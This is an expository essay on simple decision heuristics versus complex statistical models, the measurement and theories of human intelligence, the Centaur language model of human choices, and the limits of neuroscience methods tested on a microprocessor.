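In the 1990s, a group of psychologists led by Gerd Gigerenzer compared simple rules with standard statistical methods on 20 prediction problems. One of the rules, take-the-best, bases each decision on a single piece of evidence.

### Take-the-best

Take-the-best answers questions about which of two things has more of something, such as which of two American cities has more homeless people for its size. The evidence is a set of cues, which are yes-or-no facts such as whether a city has rent control. A cue's validity is the share of right answers it gives by itself:

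validity = R/(R + W)

R is the number of pairs in which the cue favours the right city, and W is the number in which it favours the wrong one. Pairs in which both cities have the same value don't count. The user works out each cue's validity from cases with known answers and ranks the cues from most to least valid. To compare two new cities, the user checks the cues in that order, stops at the first one on which the cities differ, and picks the city it favours. If no cue separates them, the user guesses.

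*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) gives figures for four cities. It lists the cues in order of validity, and a 1 means the cue points towards more homelessness.

| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
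| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so the user compares vacant homes next. Chicago has few and New Orleans doesn't, so the user correctly picks Chicago as the city with more homelessness. Between Chicago and New York, the user stops at rent control, which only New York has, and wrongly picks New York. Rent control has a validity of 0.90, so it gives the wrong answer for one pair in ten. Looking at the other cues wouldn't have helped, since five of the six cues point to more homelessness in New York and only four do in Chicago.

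Another rule, tallying, counts the cues on each side. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives each cue its own weight, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on the known cases. It also adjusts for overlap between cues, such as unemployment and poverty, which tend to go together, so that the same evidence isn't counted twice. Take-the-best and tallying do not adjust for this overlap.

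Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published the comparison in 1999. The problems included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and the drop-out rates of Chicago schools, with between 11 and 395 items to compare and between 3 and 19 cues. Half of the problems came from a textbook on regression, which makes it less likely that the group had picked them to suit its own rules. The researchers set up each method on half of the items and then gave it an out-of-sample test on the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, report the averages:

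| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases used to fit it, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new cases. Take-the-best fell by only four points and was more accurate than regression there. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall asking audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess the result. The audiences consistently predicted that take-the-best would come five to ten points behind regression, and nobody guessed that it would win.

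The experiment shows that a method using more evidence doesn't always predict better, but not that using just one reason is best. Another team tried the same problems with a Bayesian network, which estimates from the data how the cues depend on one another. It took days of computing and predicted slightly better than take-the-best, by up to three percentage points on average. The homelessness test also reduced measurements such as the unemployment rate to "above or below the median". Take-the-best needs cues in that form, but regression can normally use the full figures.

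### Bias, variance and noise

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result with a standard formula for a method's average squared error on new cases:

error = bias² + variance + noise

When many researchers apply the same method to different samples of data, bias is the gap between their average answer and the truth, and variance is how widely their answers scatter around that average. Noise is the randomness that no method can predict.

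Suppose the true average temperature on some date is 10 degrees, and four researchers estimate it from different samples. With a flexible method they get 4, 7, 13 and 16. The average is right, so the bias is zero, but the variance is 22.5. With a rigid method they get 7, 8, 8 and 9. These estimates are 2 degrees too low on average, which adds 4 (the bias squared) to the error, but the variance is only 0.5. The rigid method's total error before noise is 4.5, a fifth of the flexible method's.

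Gigerenzer and Brighton demonstrate overfitting with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to samples of 30 days, and each term they added to the equation brought the curve closer to the days in the sample. For days outside the sample, a curve with powers up to the fourth predicted best. More complicated curves did worse because they overfitted, matching the sample's accidental ups and downs as well. An extreme case is a method that memorises the result for every combination of cues. On the 20 problems it got 85 per cent of the known cases right, more than any other method could, but it cannot predict the result for a combination that was not in its data.

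More data reduces variance, so it should also shrink a simple rule's advantage. When Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) reanalysed the house prices in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100. In a task using German cities, however, Henry Brighton found that take-the-best stayed ahead at every sample size when the methods were tested only on new cities. In an earlier study of the same task, neural networks and other complex methods had appeared to overtake take-the-best once they had trained on more than 40 per cent of the cities, but Brighton noticed that the test included the training cities, which rewards overfitting. The task had only 83 cities, so even the largest sample was small.

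A more careful version of take-the-best ranks the remaining cues again after each cue, using only the pairs that are still undecided. This accounts for overlap between cues and fits known cases better, but each new ranking rests on fewer pairs and so varies more from sample to sample. On real problems the careful version usually predicted worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial problem on which take-the-best had no bias, and there the careful version predicted better because its variance was lower. A rule can therefore suit a problem perfectly in principle and still predict worse than another rule when people have to set it up from a small sample.

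### Dividing money equally

In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how investors can get the best balance of return and risk from a set of assets, given their expected returns, how much each return varies and how closely the returns move together. A much older rule divides the money equally, so that each of N assets gets 1/N. Around the fourth century, a rabbi recommended keeping a third in land, a third in merchandise and a third at hand.

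DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 models, including Markowitz's and later versions designed to cope with poor estimates. They used seven sets of market data and tested each model on months outside the data used for its estimates. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the variability of that excess return. No model consistently beat equal division on this measure or either of the other two.

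Markowitz's mathematics is correct, but it greatly magnifies errors in the numbers that people put into it. For two equally risky assets with expected returns m₁ and m₂ and correlation ρ, it divides the money in the proportions

m₁ − ρm₂ to m₂ − ρm₁

An early draft, *1/N* (2006), gives an example in which both assets really return 8 per cent and the correlation is 0.99, so each asset gets half. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first return at 9 per cent, the proportions become 1.08 to −0.91. Scaled to add up to 100 per cent, that is 635 per cent in the first asset and −535 per cent in the second. This error of one percentage point would require an investor with £100 to borrow and sell £535 worth of the second asset to buy more of the first.

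DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data Markowitz's model would need to beat equal division. With figures typical of the American stock market, it would need about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors commonly use five or ten years. The models are more likely to beat equal division when there are few assets and when the ideal portfolio is far better than an equal one. This result is more useful than a list of wins and losses, because investors can use it to decide when to abandon the rule. The calculation depends on theory, because there are no 500-year records of stock prices to check it against.

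The finding has held up reasonably well. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the tests with data up to 2023, which include the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. No strategy beat equal division on every dataset, although more strategies than before beat it on at least one. For a set of American industries, Markowitz's basic model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 when fitted and tested on the same months but only 0.06 on new months, compared with 0.22 for equal division. On another set of 24 portfolios, the model reached 0.42 on new months and equal division only 0.19. A researcher who tested only one of these sets could have reported a clear win for either method, depending on the set. Li tested 13 strategies that other researchers had reported as successful, using about 6,000 samples of American stocks. They beat equal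 division significantly in no more than a tenth of the samples.

### Forecasting flu from last week

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu. According to slides by Gigerenzer, Google analysed some 50 million search terms and settled on 45 variables. The system failed to predict the swine flu outbreak of 2009, so Google increased the number of variables to 160. Google shut the service down in 2015.

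Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* shows the results from March 2007 to August 2015. The recency forecasts almost coincide with the real figures, while Google's deviate from them.

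This is weaker evidence for simplicity than the portfolio study. The recency rule starts from a count of patients, which somebody has to collect in time, whereas Google tried to infer the number from searches. The rule also corrects itself every week. Castle, in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, agrees that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but suspects that the recency rule succeeds because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. A complex model that used last week's count could adapt too.

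In their *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, Katsikopoulos and colleagues offered a second simple rule, which predicts that the latest change will repeat. If flu accounts for 3 per cent of visits one week and 4 per cent the next, this rule predicts 5 per cent and the recency rule predicts 4. The new rule is better while an epidemic grows steadily. If the epidemic has just peaked and the figure drops back to 3, the new rule is wrong by two percentage points and the recency rule by one. Choosing between them requires some idea of how epidemics develop.

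### What theory adds to the rules

No rule can do without such ideas. By the no-free-lunch theorems, all rules predict equally well on average across all possible worlds. Suppose a doctor has seen whether nine patients recovered and must predict whether the tenth will. In two possible worlds, the first nine patients have the same outcomes, but the tenth recovers in only one. The doctor has the same evidence in both worlds, so any fixed rule gives the same prediction in both and is right in only one. *Cognitive success* points out that researchers have proved more encouraging results about prediction, but that these hold only under restrictive conditions or in the infinitely long run.

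So a rule that predicts well must fit something about its surroundings, as the left-hand rule fits mazes with connected walls. Gigerenzer's group calls this fit ecological rationality and has worked out some of the conditions for it. If the best weights for the cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, for example, each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones, so the lower cues can never outweigh a higher one. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that no weighted sum can then do better than take-the-best, provided the cues are in the right order. Only 4 of the 20 problems had weights of this kind. Martignon and Hoffrage also showed that tallying becomes very accurate when there are very many cues, because the errors of individual cues cancel out.

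Parpart and colleagues derived the rules from something more general. In Bayesian statistics a prior is what a model assumes before it sees any data, and a strong prior takes a lot of data to change. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior. Their first model knows in advance which way each cue points and assumes that its weight is probably small, with a number η (eta) setting how small. Before any data arrive, the average weight is

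η√(2/π), or about 0.8η

If η is large, the data determine the weights and the model behaves much like regression. If η is 0.001, a modest amount of data hardly changes the weights, and they all stay at about 0.0008. A comparison depends only on which side has the larger total, so these equal weights give the same answers as weights of 1. Tallying is therefore the limit of the model as its prior becomes infinitely strong.

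A second model has a prior against correcting for overlap between cues. When this prior becomes infinitely strong, each cue counts according to its own record alone, as in take-the-best. If the model also acts only on the strongest cue, it gives the same answers as take-the-best. Parpart and colleagues did not derive that last step from the prior. Their work therefore gives a better explanation of why ignoring overlap can help than of why anyone should stop at one cue.

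On all 20 problems, priors of intermediate strength predicted best. This contradicts Gigerenzer and Brighton's strong claim that in cases like these, a mind would gain nothing from a more complex strategy even if thinking took no effort. According to Parpart and colleagues, extra information hurts predictions only when a model gives it too much weight. Tallying is related to their model somewhat as Kepler's third law is related to Newton's theory, which corrects it. But Newton's correction follows from masses that astronomers can measure, whereas the best strength for a prior varies from problem to problem, and someone with only twenty cases to learn from may choose a poor one.

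Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, made practical use of the connection. Their method chooses the weights that minimise

error on known cases + θ × (distance from the simple rule's weights)²

When θ (theta) is zero, the model is ordinary regression, and as θ grows its answer approaches that of the simple rule. Trained on only 50 pairs from each of the 20 problems, the model predicted well at every value of θ tested. The usual version, which pulls all the weights towards zero, did badly when the pull was too strong. So did a version that pulled towards regression's own weights after shuffling them among the cues. The simple rules therefore helped because they contained roughly correct information about the problems, not merely because they held the weights steady.

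### The cost of thinking

Parpart and colleagues deliberately left out the effort that a method takes. Resource-rational analysis puts it back. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat human thinking as the best use of limited computing power, an approach close to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. In simple terms, the best rule is the one with the highest value of

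expected value of its decisions − cost of reaching them

Suppose that on the 20 problems a rival method is three percentage points more accurate than take-the-best, about the same advantage as the Bayesian network had, but uses all the available cues, an average of 7.7 instead of 2.4. If a correct answer is worth £100, the extra accuracy is worth £3 per question and requires 5.3 more cues. Take-the-best is therefore the better choice if looking up a cue costs more than about 57p.

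Gigerenzer and Todd, in *Fast and Frugal Heuristics*, argue that working out when to stop thinking can take more thought than the original problem. Their example is Charles Darwin, who listed reasons for and against marrying. To stop at the ideal moment, he would have to estimate, after writing down two consequences of marriage, how much a third might change his mind and what else he could do with the time, such as dissecting another barnacle. He would then have to consider whether that calculation was worth making, and so on without end.

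The objection refutes the idea that people do these sums in their heads. It is weaker if a researcher does the sums and people acquire the resulting rule by learning or evolution. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a similar case from medicine. Doctors can sort heart attack patients into high and low risk by asking at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heartbeat. This is more accurate than some complex statistical methods, but Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that finding the right three questions can take a lot of computing.

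Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, complains that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes go from using the method to claiming that people are resource-rational. This matters because researchers can make almost any habit look ideal if they choose how much effort thinking takes after seeing how people behave. To test the theory, they have to measure or vary that effort separately and predict how behaviour will change.

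### Kahneman, Tversky and Gigerenzer

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had made heuristics famous by linking them to errors. In experiments from the 1970s onwards, they found that people's judgements depart from logic and probability theory in regular ways. Pothos and Pleskac (2022) describe the best-known example in *Rethinking Rationality*. People read a description of a woman named Linda that suggests she is a feminist and not a bank teller. They then tend to rank "feminist and bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould said that even though he knew the answer, a little voice in his head kept shouting "but she can't be just a bank teller; read the description".

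People also judge the same gamble more favourably when they hear the chance of winning than when they hear the chance of losing. Capuchin monkeys similarly prefer to trade with an experimenter who offers a little food and sometimes adds some, rather than one who offers more and sometimes takes some away, even when the average amount they get is the same.

Gigerenzer objects to the standard these experiments use. He thinks we should judge a rule by how well it works in its usual surroundings, not by whether its answers are consistent with one another. He and Brighton complain that Kahneman and Tversky said heuristics were sometimes good but designed virtually every experiment to expose a mistake. Gigerenzer also finds their explanations too vague. They attributed errors to "availability" or "representativeness", but these labels don't specify a procedure. Take-the-best is precise enough to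 run on a computer, so a test can show that it performs worse than another model.

A precise rule can at least suggest why experiments disagree. In the 1960s, psychologists found that people rely too much on base rates (how common something is in general), but in the following decades they found that people ignore them. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that someone using take-the-best could do either, depending on how high they rank the base rate among their cues. To test this, researchers would need to know the ranking beforehand.

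Pothos and Pleskac partly support Gigerenzer, because they see little evidence that people's inconsistencies do them much harm. But some clearly can, since the doctor who says 90 per cent after every positive test, when the true chance is 1 in 12, makes bad forecasts by any standard. The two research programmes also measured different things. Kahneman and Tversky looked for problems on which ordinary judgement fails, and found that the failures are systematic, as Wimsatt says of heuristics in general. Such experiments can't show how often people go wrong in daily life. The 20 prediction problems give a better idea of how a rule performs across many tasks, but a computer applied the rules, so the results don't establish that people use them.

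Other experiments have tested how people make decisions. Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage asked people to judge which of four companies had the highest profit, and let them look up six facts about each. When people had 50 seconds, a simple way of adding up the evidence described their choices best. When they had only 20 seconds, their choices fitted a version of take-the-best more closely. In another experiment, Rieskamp and Philipp Otto had people act as bank consultants and choose the more creditworthy of two firms. At first only about 30 per cent of the choices agreed with take-the-best. The participants then started getting feedback after each choice on whether they had been right. For one group, take-the-best gave the correct answer about 90 per cent of the time, and for the other group, weighing all the evidence did. The first group's choices moved towards take-the-best and the second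 group's moved away from it, although nobody had taught either group a rule.

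## Measuring and predicting human intelligence without an agreed explanation

Researchers can test a rule such as take-the-best by checking its answers against the correct ones. Nobody can look up how intelligent a person is, but psychologists have measured intelligence for more than a century, and schools, armies and employers have relied on the results.

### Binet's practical test

The modern intelligence test began in Paris as a way to find children who needed special teaching. Binet (1905) described a series of increasingly difficult tasks, devised with Théodore Simon, in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match in front of the child and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In a slightly harder one, the child has to tell by sight which is food, a piece of chocolate or a wooden cube of similar size.

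Binet said the scale was "not a theoretical work". He and Simon had tried many tasks at the Salpêtrière hospital and in Paris primary schools, and had dropped those that didn't help. They gave up one promising task, learning a passage by heart, because it took five of the twenty minutes they had before a child got tired. Binet mocked psychologists who invented tests from theory and never tried them in a school, comparing them to a man who colonises Algeria on a map without taking off his dressing gown.

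Francis Galton had already tried to measure intelligence using his theory that it depended on the sharpness of the senses, as Minton (1998) explains in an introduction to Binet's paper. Binet pointed out that Helen Keller was blind and deaf but very intelligent. Binet had a loose theory of his own, that judgement mattered far more than memory, and he worded some memory tasks to tempt children into absurd answers. He set this theory aside where it didn't help, as with children under two.

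Binet also denied that his scale measured intelligence the way a ruler measures length, because two minds cannot be laid side by side to see how much one exceeds the other. The scale could only rank children and show how many years a child was ahead of or behind others of the same age, which was enough for its purpose.

### Spearman's correlations

A year earlier, the English psychologist Charles Spearman had reported a more surprising regularity in *General Intelligence* (1904), which compared schoolchildren's marks in different subjects with their ability to tell musical notes apart. He used correlations. A correlation is 0 when two measures are unrelated, 1 when they always go together, and negative when one falls as the other rises. In his best set of data, from 22 boys at a preparatory school, all 15 correlations between six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 to 0.83. Boys who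 were good at classics also tended to be good at mathematics, music and telling notes apart.

The correlations also formed a pattern. Suppose that a single general factor is the only thing the tests have in common, and that two tests correlate with it at a₁ and a₂. The correlation between the tests is then

r = a₁ × a₂

If this is right, dividing the correlation for classics by the one for English should give about the same answer whatever third subject we compare them with, because the third subject's share cancels out. In Spearman's data it nearly does:

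| | French | Mathematics | Telling notes apart | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| English | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Classics divided by English | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.24 |

Spearman concluded that different kinds of intellectual work share a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left its nature to later research, and noted that physicists had measured electricity precisely without knowing what it was. He was less cautious about his numbers. He scaled up the correlation between intelligence and sharpness of the senses to allow for measurement error, and got a result slightly above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. He averaged it with the result of another formula and announced that the two abilities shared exactly the same common element.

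The positive correlations have held up much better than that claim. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results, which supported a hierarchy with specific skills at the bottom, broader abilities above them and a general factor at the top. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports wide agreement on such a hierarchy. But psychologists could agree on the pattern without agreeing on its cause. Spearman suspected the cause was a kind of "mental energy", although according to Science News' *Essence of g* he had trouble defining what the general factor measured or how it worked.

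### What test scores predict

Intelligence tests predict school results well. Ian Deary and colleagues compared the test scores of more than 70,000 English children at age 11 with their national examination results at 16. They reported in 2007 that the general factor in the tests correlated 0.81 with a general factor in the examinations. Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples in 2015 and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence test scores and ordinary school grades, which also depend on effort and on the teacher.

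Predictions about work are weaker, and researchers disagree about how much weaker. For years the standard estimate was a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. That figure included a large upward correction, which reviewers made to account for how firms select applicants. If a firm hires only applicants with high scores, their scores differ little, so the test seems to predict less among them than it would have among all the applicants.

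In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues objected that most of the studies had tested people who already had the job, and that employers had usually not chosen them by their scores on that test. They argued that the large correction was therefore unjustified, and without it they got 0.31. When they later reviewed only studies from this century, they got 0.22. In-Sue Oh and colleagues replied that leaving out the correction makes the estimates too low.

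A correlation, r, is easier to judge as a probability. If test scores and results both follow a bell curve, the chance that a person in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the result is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians.

| Result predicted | Correlation | Chance that a top-half scorer has a top-half result |
|---|---|---|
| General factor in examinations at 16 | 0.81 | 80% |
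| School grades | 0.54 | 68% |
| Job performance, 1998 estimate | 0.51 | 67% |
| Job performance, 2022 estimate | 0.31 | 60% |
| Job performance, studies from this century | 0.22 | 57% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so even the lowest estimate could be useful to an employer who hires thousands of people, though it is little help in judging any one of them. The argument over the correction is about statistics, so a theory of intelligence wouldn't settle it, but one might help explain why the recent figure is so low. Jobs may now depend more on teamwork and dealing with customers, and nobody can work out from the general factor how much difference that should make.

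### Rival explanations of the same correlations

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different tests can be correlated without any single property of the brain affecting every test, although the simplest explanation is that people differ in one such property, such as the brain's speed or efficiency.

Suppose the mind contains 100 small independent elements, and having one of them in good measure says nothing about having any other. Each test draws on 50 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of the elements it uses. Two such tests will share about 25 elements. If all the elements vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the tests is the number they share divided by the number each uses:

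25/50 = 0.5

The figure depends on the draw but will usually lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The tests overlap, but this mind has no general factor.

Thomson's model can reproduce Spearman's pattern. If one test uses a fraction p₁ of all the elements and another uses a fraction p₂, their expected correlation is about √p₁ × √p₂. This is Spearman's formula with √p₁ and √p₂ in place of the correlations with a general factor, so the ratios in the table of school subjects would be nearly constant under either theory. Testing more boys in more subjects would make the table more accurate but would not show which theory was right.

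Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in 2006. They suggested that abilities start out independent and then help one another grow. A child who reads well can learn more arithmetic from a book, for instance. In a version with only two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit plus a fraction m of the other ability:

reading = reading limit + m × arithmetic
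arithmetic = arithmetic limit + m × reading

If m is 0.25 and a child's limits for reading and arithmetic are both 6, both abilities settle at 8. Another child with the same arithmetic limit but a reading limit of 12 reaches 14.4 in reading and 9.6 in arithmetic. The second child is better at both, although the two children differ only in their reading limit. Across many children whose limits are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the two abilities would be 2m/(1 + m²), or about 0.47.

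Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's. Every test question needs some specific skill, such as vocabulary, and some general processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. In simplified form, the chance of a right answer is the chance that the general processes succeed multiplied by the chance that the specific skill does. Someone with a 0.5 chance on the general part and 0.9 on vocabulary would get 45% of the questions right, and a perfect vocabulary would raise this only to 50%. Because many different tests use the same general processes, those processes limit performance on all of them, and the scores correlate. Kovacs and Conway regard the general factor as a summary of the scores, not as something in the head that causes them.

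An employer who only wants to rank applicants doesn't need to know which theory is true, because the total score predicts equally well either way. The theory does matter to a teacher who wants to raise children's abilities. If the scores correlate only because of a fixed general factor, extra reading lessons should improve reading and little else. Under mutualism, raising the first child's reading limit from 6 to 12 would also raise arithmetic by a fifth.

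Following people over time can help distinguish between the theories. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported on 785 people aged 14 to 25 who had taken vocabulary and reasoning tests twice. Those who started with a higher score in either skill improved more in the other, as mutualism predicts. This is decent evidence for mutualism at those ages, but it doesn't rule out a general cause or overlapping processes as well.

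### Predicting individual choices with Centaur

Intelligence tests predict how well people will do overall. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to predict the individual choices people make in psychological experiments. The researchers started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments rewritten as plain text, covering more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. The loss counted only the words that recorded people's choices, so the model learned to predict those choices and not the experiments' instructions.

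The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of 64 per cent), Llama without the extra training 0.58 (56 per cent), and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments 0.56 (57 per cent). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

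Centaur also predicted choices well in experiments that differed from its training data. Psych-101 included a game in which people fly spaceships to other planets to look for treasure. Centaur predicted choices in a magic-carpet version of the game, which was not in Psych-101, better than a specialised model did. It also predicted people's answers to logic puzzles better than Llama did, although the researchers had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data.

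Critics did not think this explained anything. The New York Times (2025) quoted the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest, who called prediction "a red herring" here because the team had used no theory of cognition to build the model. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism and therefore leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) adds that the model has none of the basic limits of a human mind and behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

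Some of the publicity invited this reaction. The NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us* described a model that combined transparent explanation with reliable prediction. Binz more modestly agreed in The New York Times that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and hoped that it would serve as a benchmark for theories. The paper leaves the task of turning the model into a unified theory to future research.

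The researchers' best reply is a case study in which Centaur helped them find a rule that people can read. Participants had chosen between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of known reliability. The original study had compared take-the-best, tallying and a weighted sum of the ratings. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe how participants chose. It suggested, among other things, that they count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. This rule fitted better than the three original rules but much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra adjustable parameters.

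The team then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the new rule had missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict order with a weighted average of tallying and take-the-best. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, while the two least reliable experts like product B. Tallying favours B by 2 to 1. The study's version of take-the-best gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so it favours A by 1 to 0.375. If take-the-best counts for 70 per cent of the average, A wins by 1 to about 0.86, but if each rule counts for half, B wins. The combined rule, which can be calculated by hand, did as well as Centaur, with a score of 71.7.

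So researchers can use a model that explains nothing by itself to find where their explanations fail. However, the case study covers one small experiment, and people had to notice the pattern and write the rule.

### Whether Centaur uses the right information

Another dispute concerns how Centaur makes its predictions. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu suspected that it might rely on patterns in people's earlier choices and make little use of information about the task. For example, someone who has pressed the left button nine times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about.

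Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on four tasks by removing the instructions or replacing them with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did, and Liu and Ding concluded that it did not truly understand the instructions. The result with the false order is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems, because the text still contained the person's earlier choices, which weren't all J, so a good predictor of that person should ignore the order. Centaur also did best with the true instructions, so it was using them to some extent. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that the study had not refuted the wider programme but had done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

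Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on 14 smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101. They kept each person's choices but replaced the feedback and what the person had seen with generic words. Across 27 experiments, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and did worse than chance. Earlier choices alone therefore can't account for the success of these models. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, found something similar with Centaur itself. In nine studies of how programmers read code, Centaur matched people's answers better than Llama did and depended less on their previous answers.

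Oh and Gobet also found that, with new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights could match one with 70 billion. But on 18 experiments from outside the training data, only 3 of their 14 models beat the best ordinary language model in the study, which had no training on human choices. They conclude that such models can estimate how much of people's behaviour in a familiar kind of experiment is predictable, but are not theories. A readable theory that predicts much less than that estimate has missed some of the patterns in the behaviour.

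Musslick (2025) judges Centaur by a standard that doesn't require explanation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very useful although it doesn't model how a protein folds. A simulator of human behaviour could be useful in the same way if it reproduced the effects psychologists have found in experiments and worked for new ones. Musslick thinks Centaur is a significant step but not yet reliable enough to stand in for participants.

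### Neuroscience's methods on a known machine

Looking inside the brain might seem a better way to explain intelligence than predicting behaviour. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested some of neuroscience's usual methods on a chip whose workings engineers already know, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers and game consoles. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate it running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

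Neuroscientists often study what people or animals can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Jonas and Kording applied this method to a chip, disabling its transistors one at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 stopped only one or two games, because they are parts of simple circuits that add or store numbers, and some games need a particular circuit to start while others don't. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that some of these transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

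Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some neurons respond to certain sights. But these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves but were only by-products. A standard method for finding which areas influence one another got several connections right and missed others. The analysis of all the transistors together did pick out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. None of these methods came close to showing what an engineering student knows, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next.

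Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too quickly from a chip to a brain. They also watched the chip only while it started three games, and the damage experiments might have been more informative if it had repeated a single operation, such as addition. But the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain. It has one kind of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. It also behaves the same way every time, and the researchers could record and change anything in it. In Marr's terms, complete access to the hardware did not reveal the procedure, just as with trained neural networks.

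In an earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. Every computer that no longer displays a picture has a damaged video card, so she concludes that the card is necessary for the picture. She is right, but she still doesn't know how a computer works. The moral is that neuroscience keeps discovering effects but lacks an equally strong standard model from which to derive them.

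### Newell's complaint

Allen Newell, whose problem-solving program Dreyfus had criticised, made much the same complaint about psychology in 1973. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, he wrote that he admired his colleagues' individual experiments but couldn't see what they added up to. He listed dozens of phenomena psychologists had found and about two dozen either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. He doubted that another thirty years of the same work would produce a science of the mind. One remedy he proposed was a single program that could do many experimental tasks, or even take a whole intelligence test.

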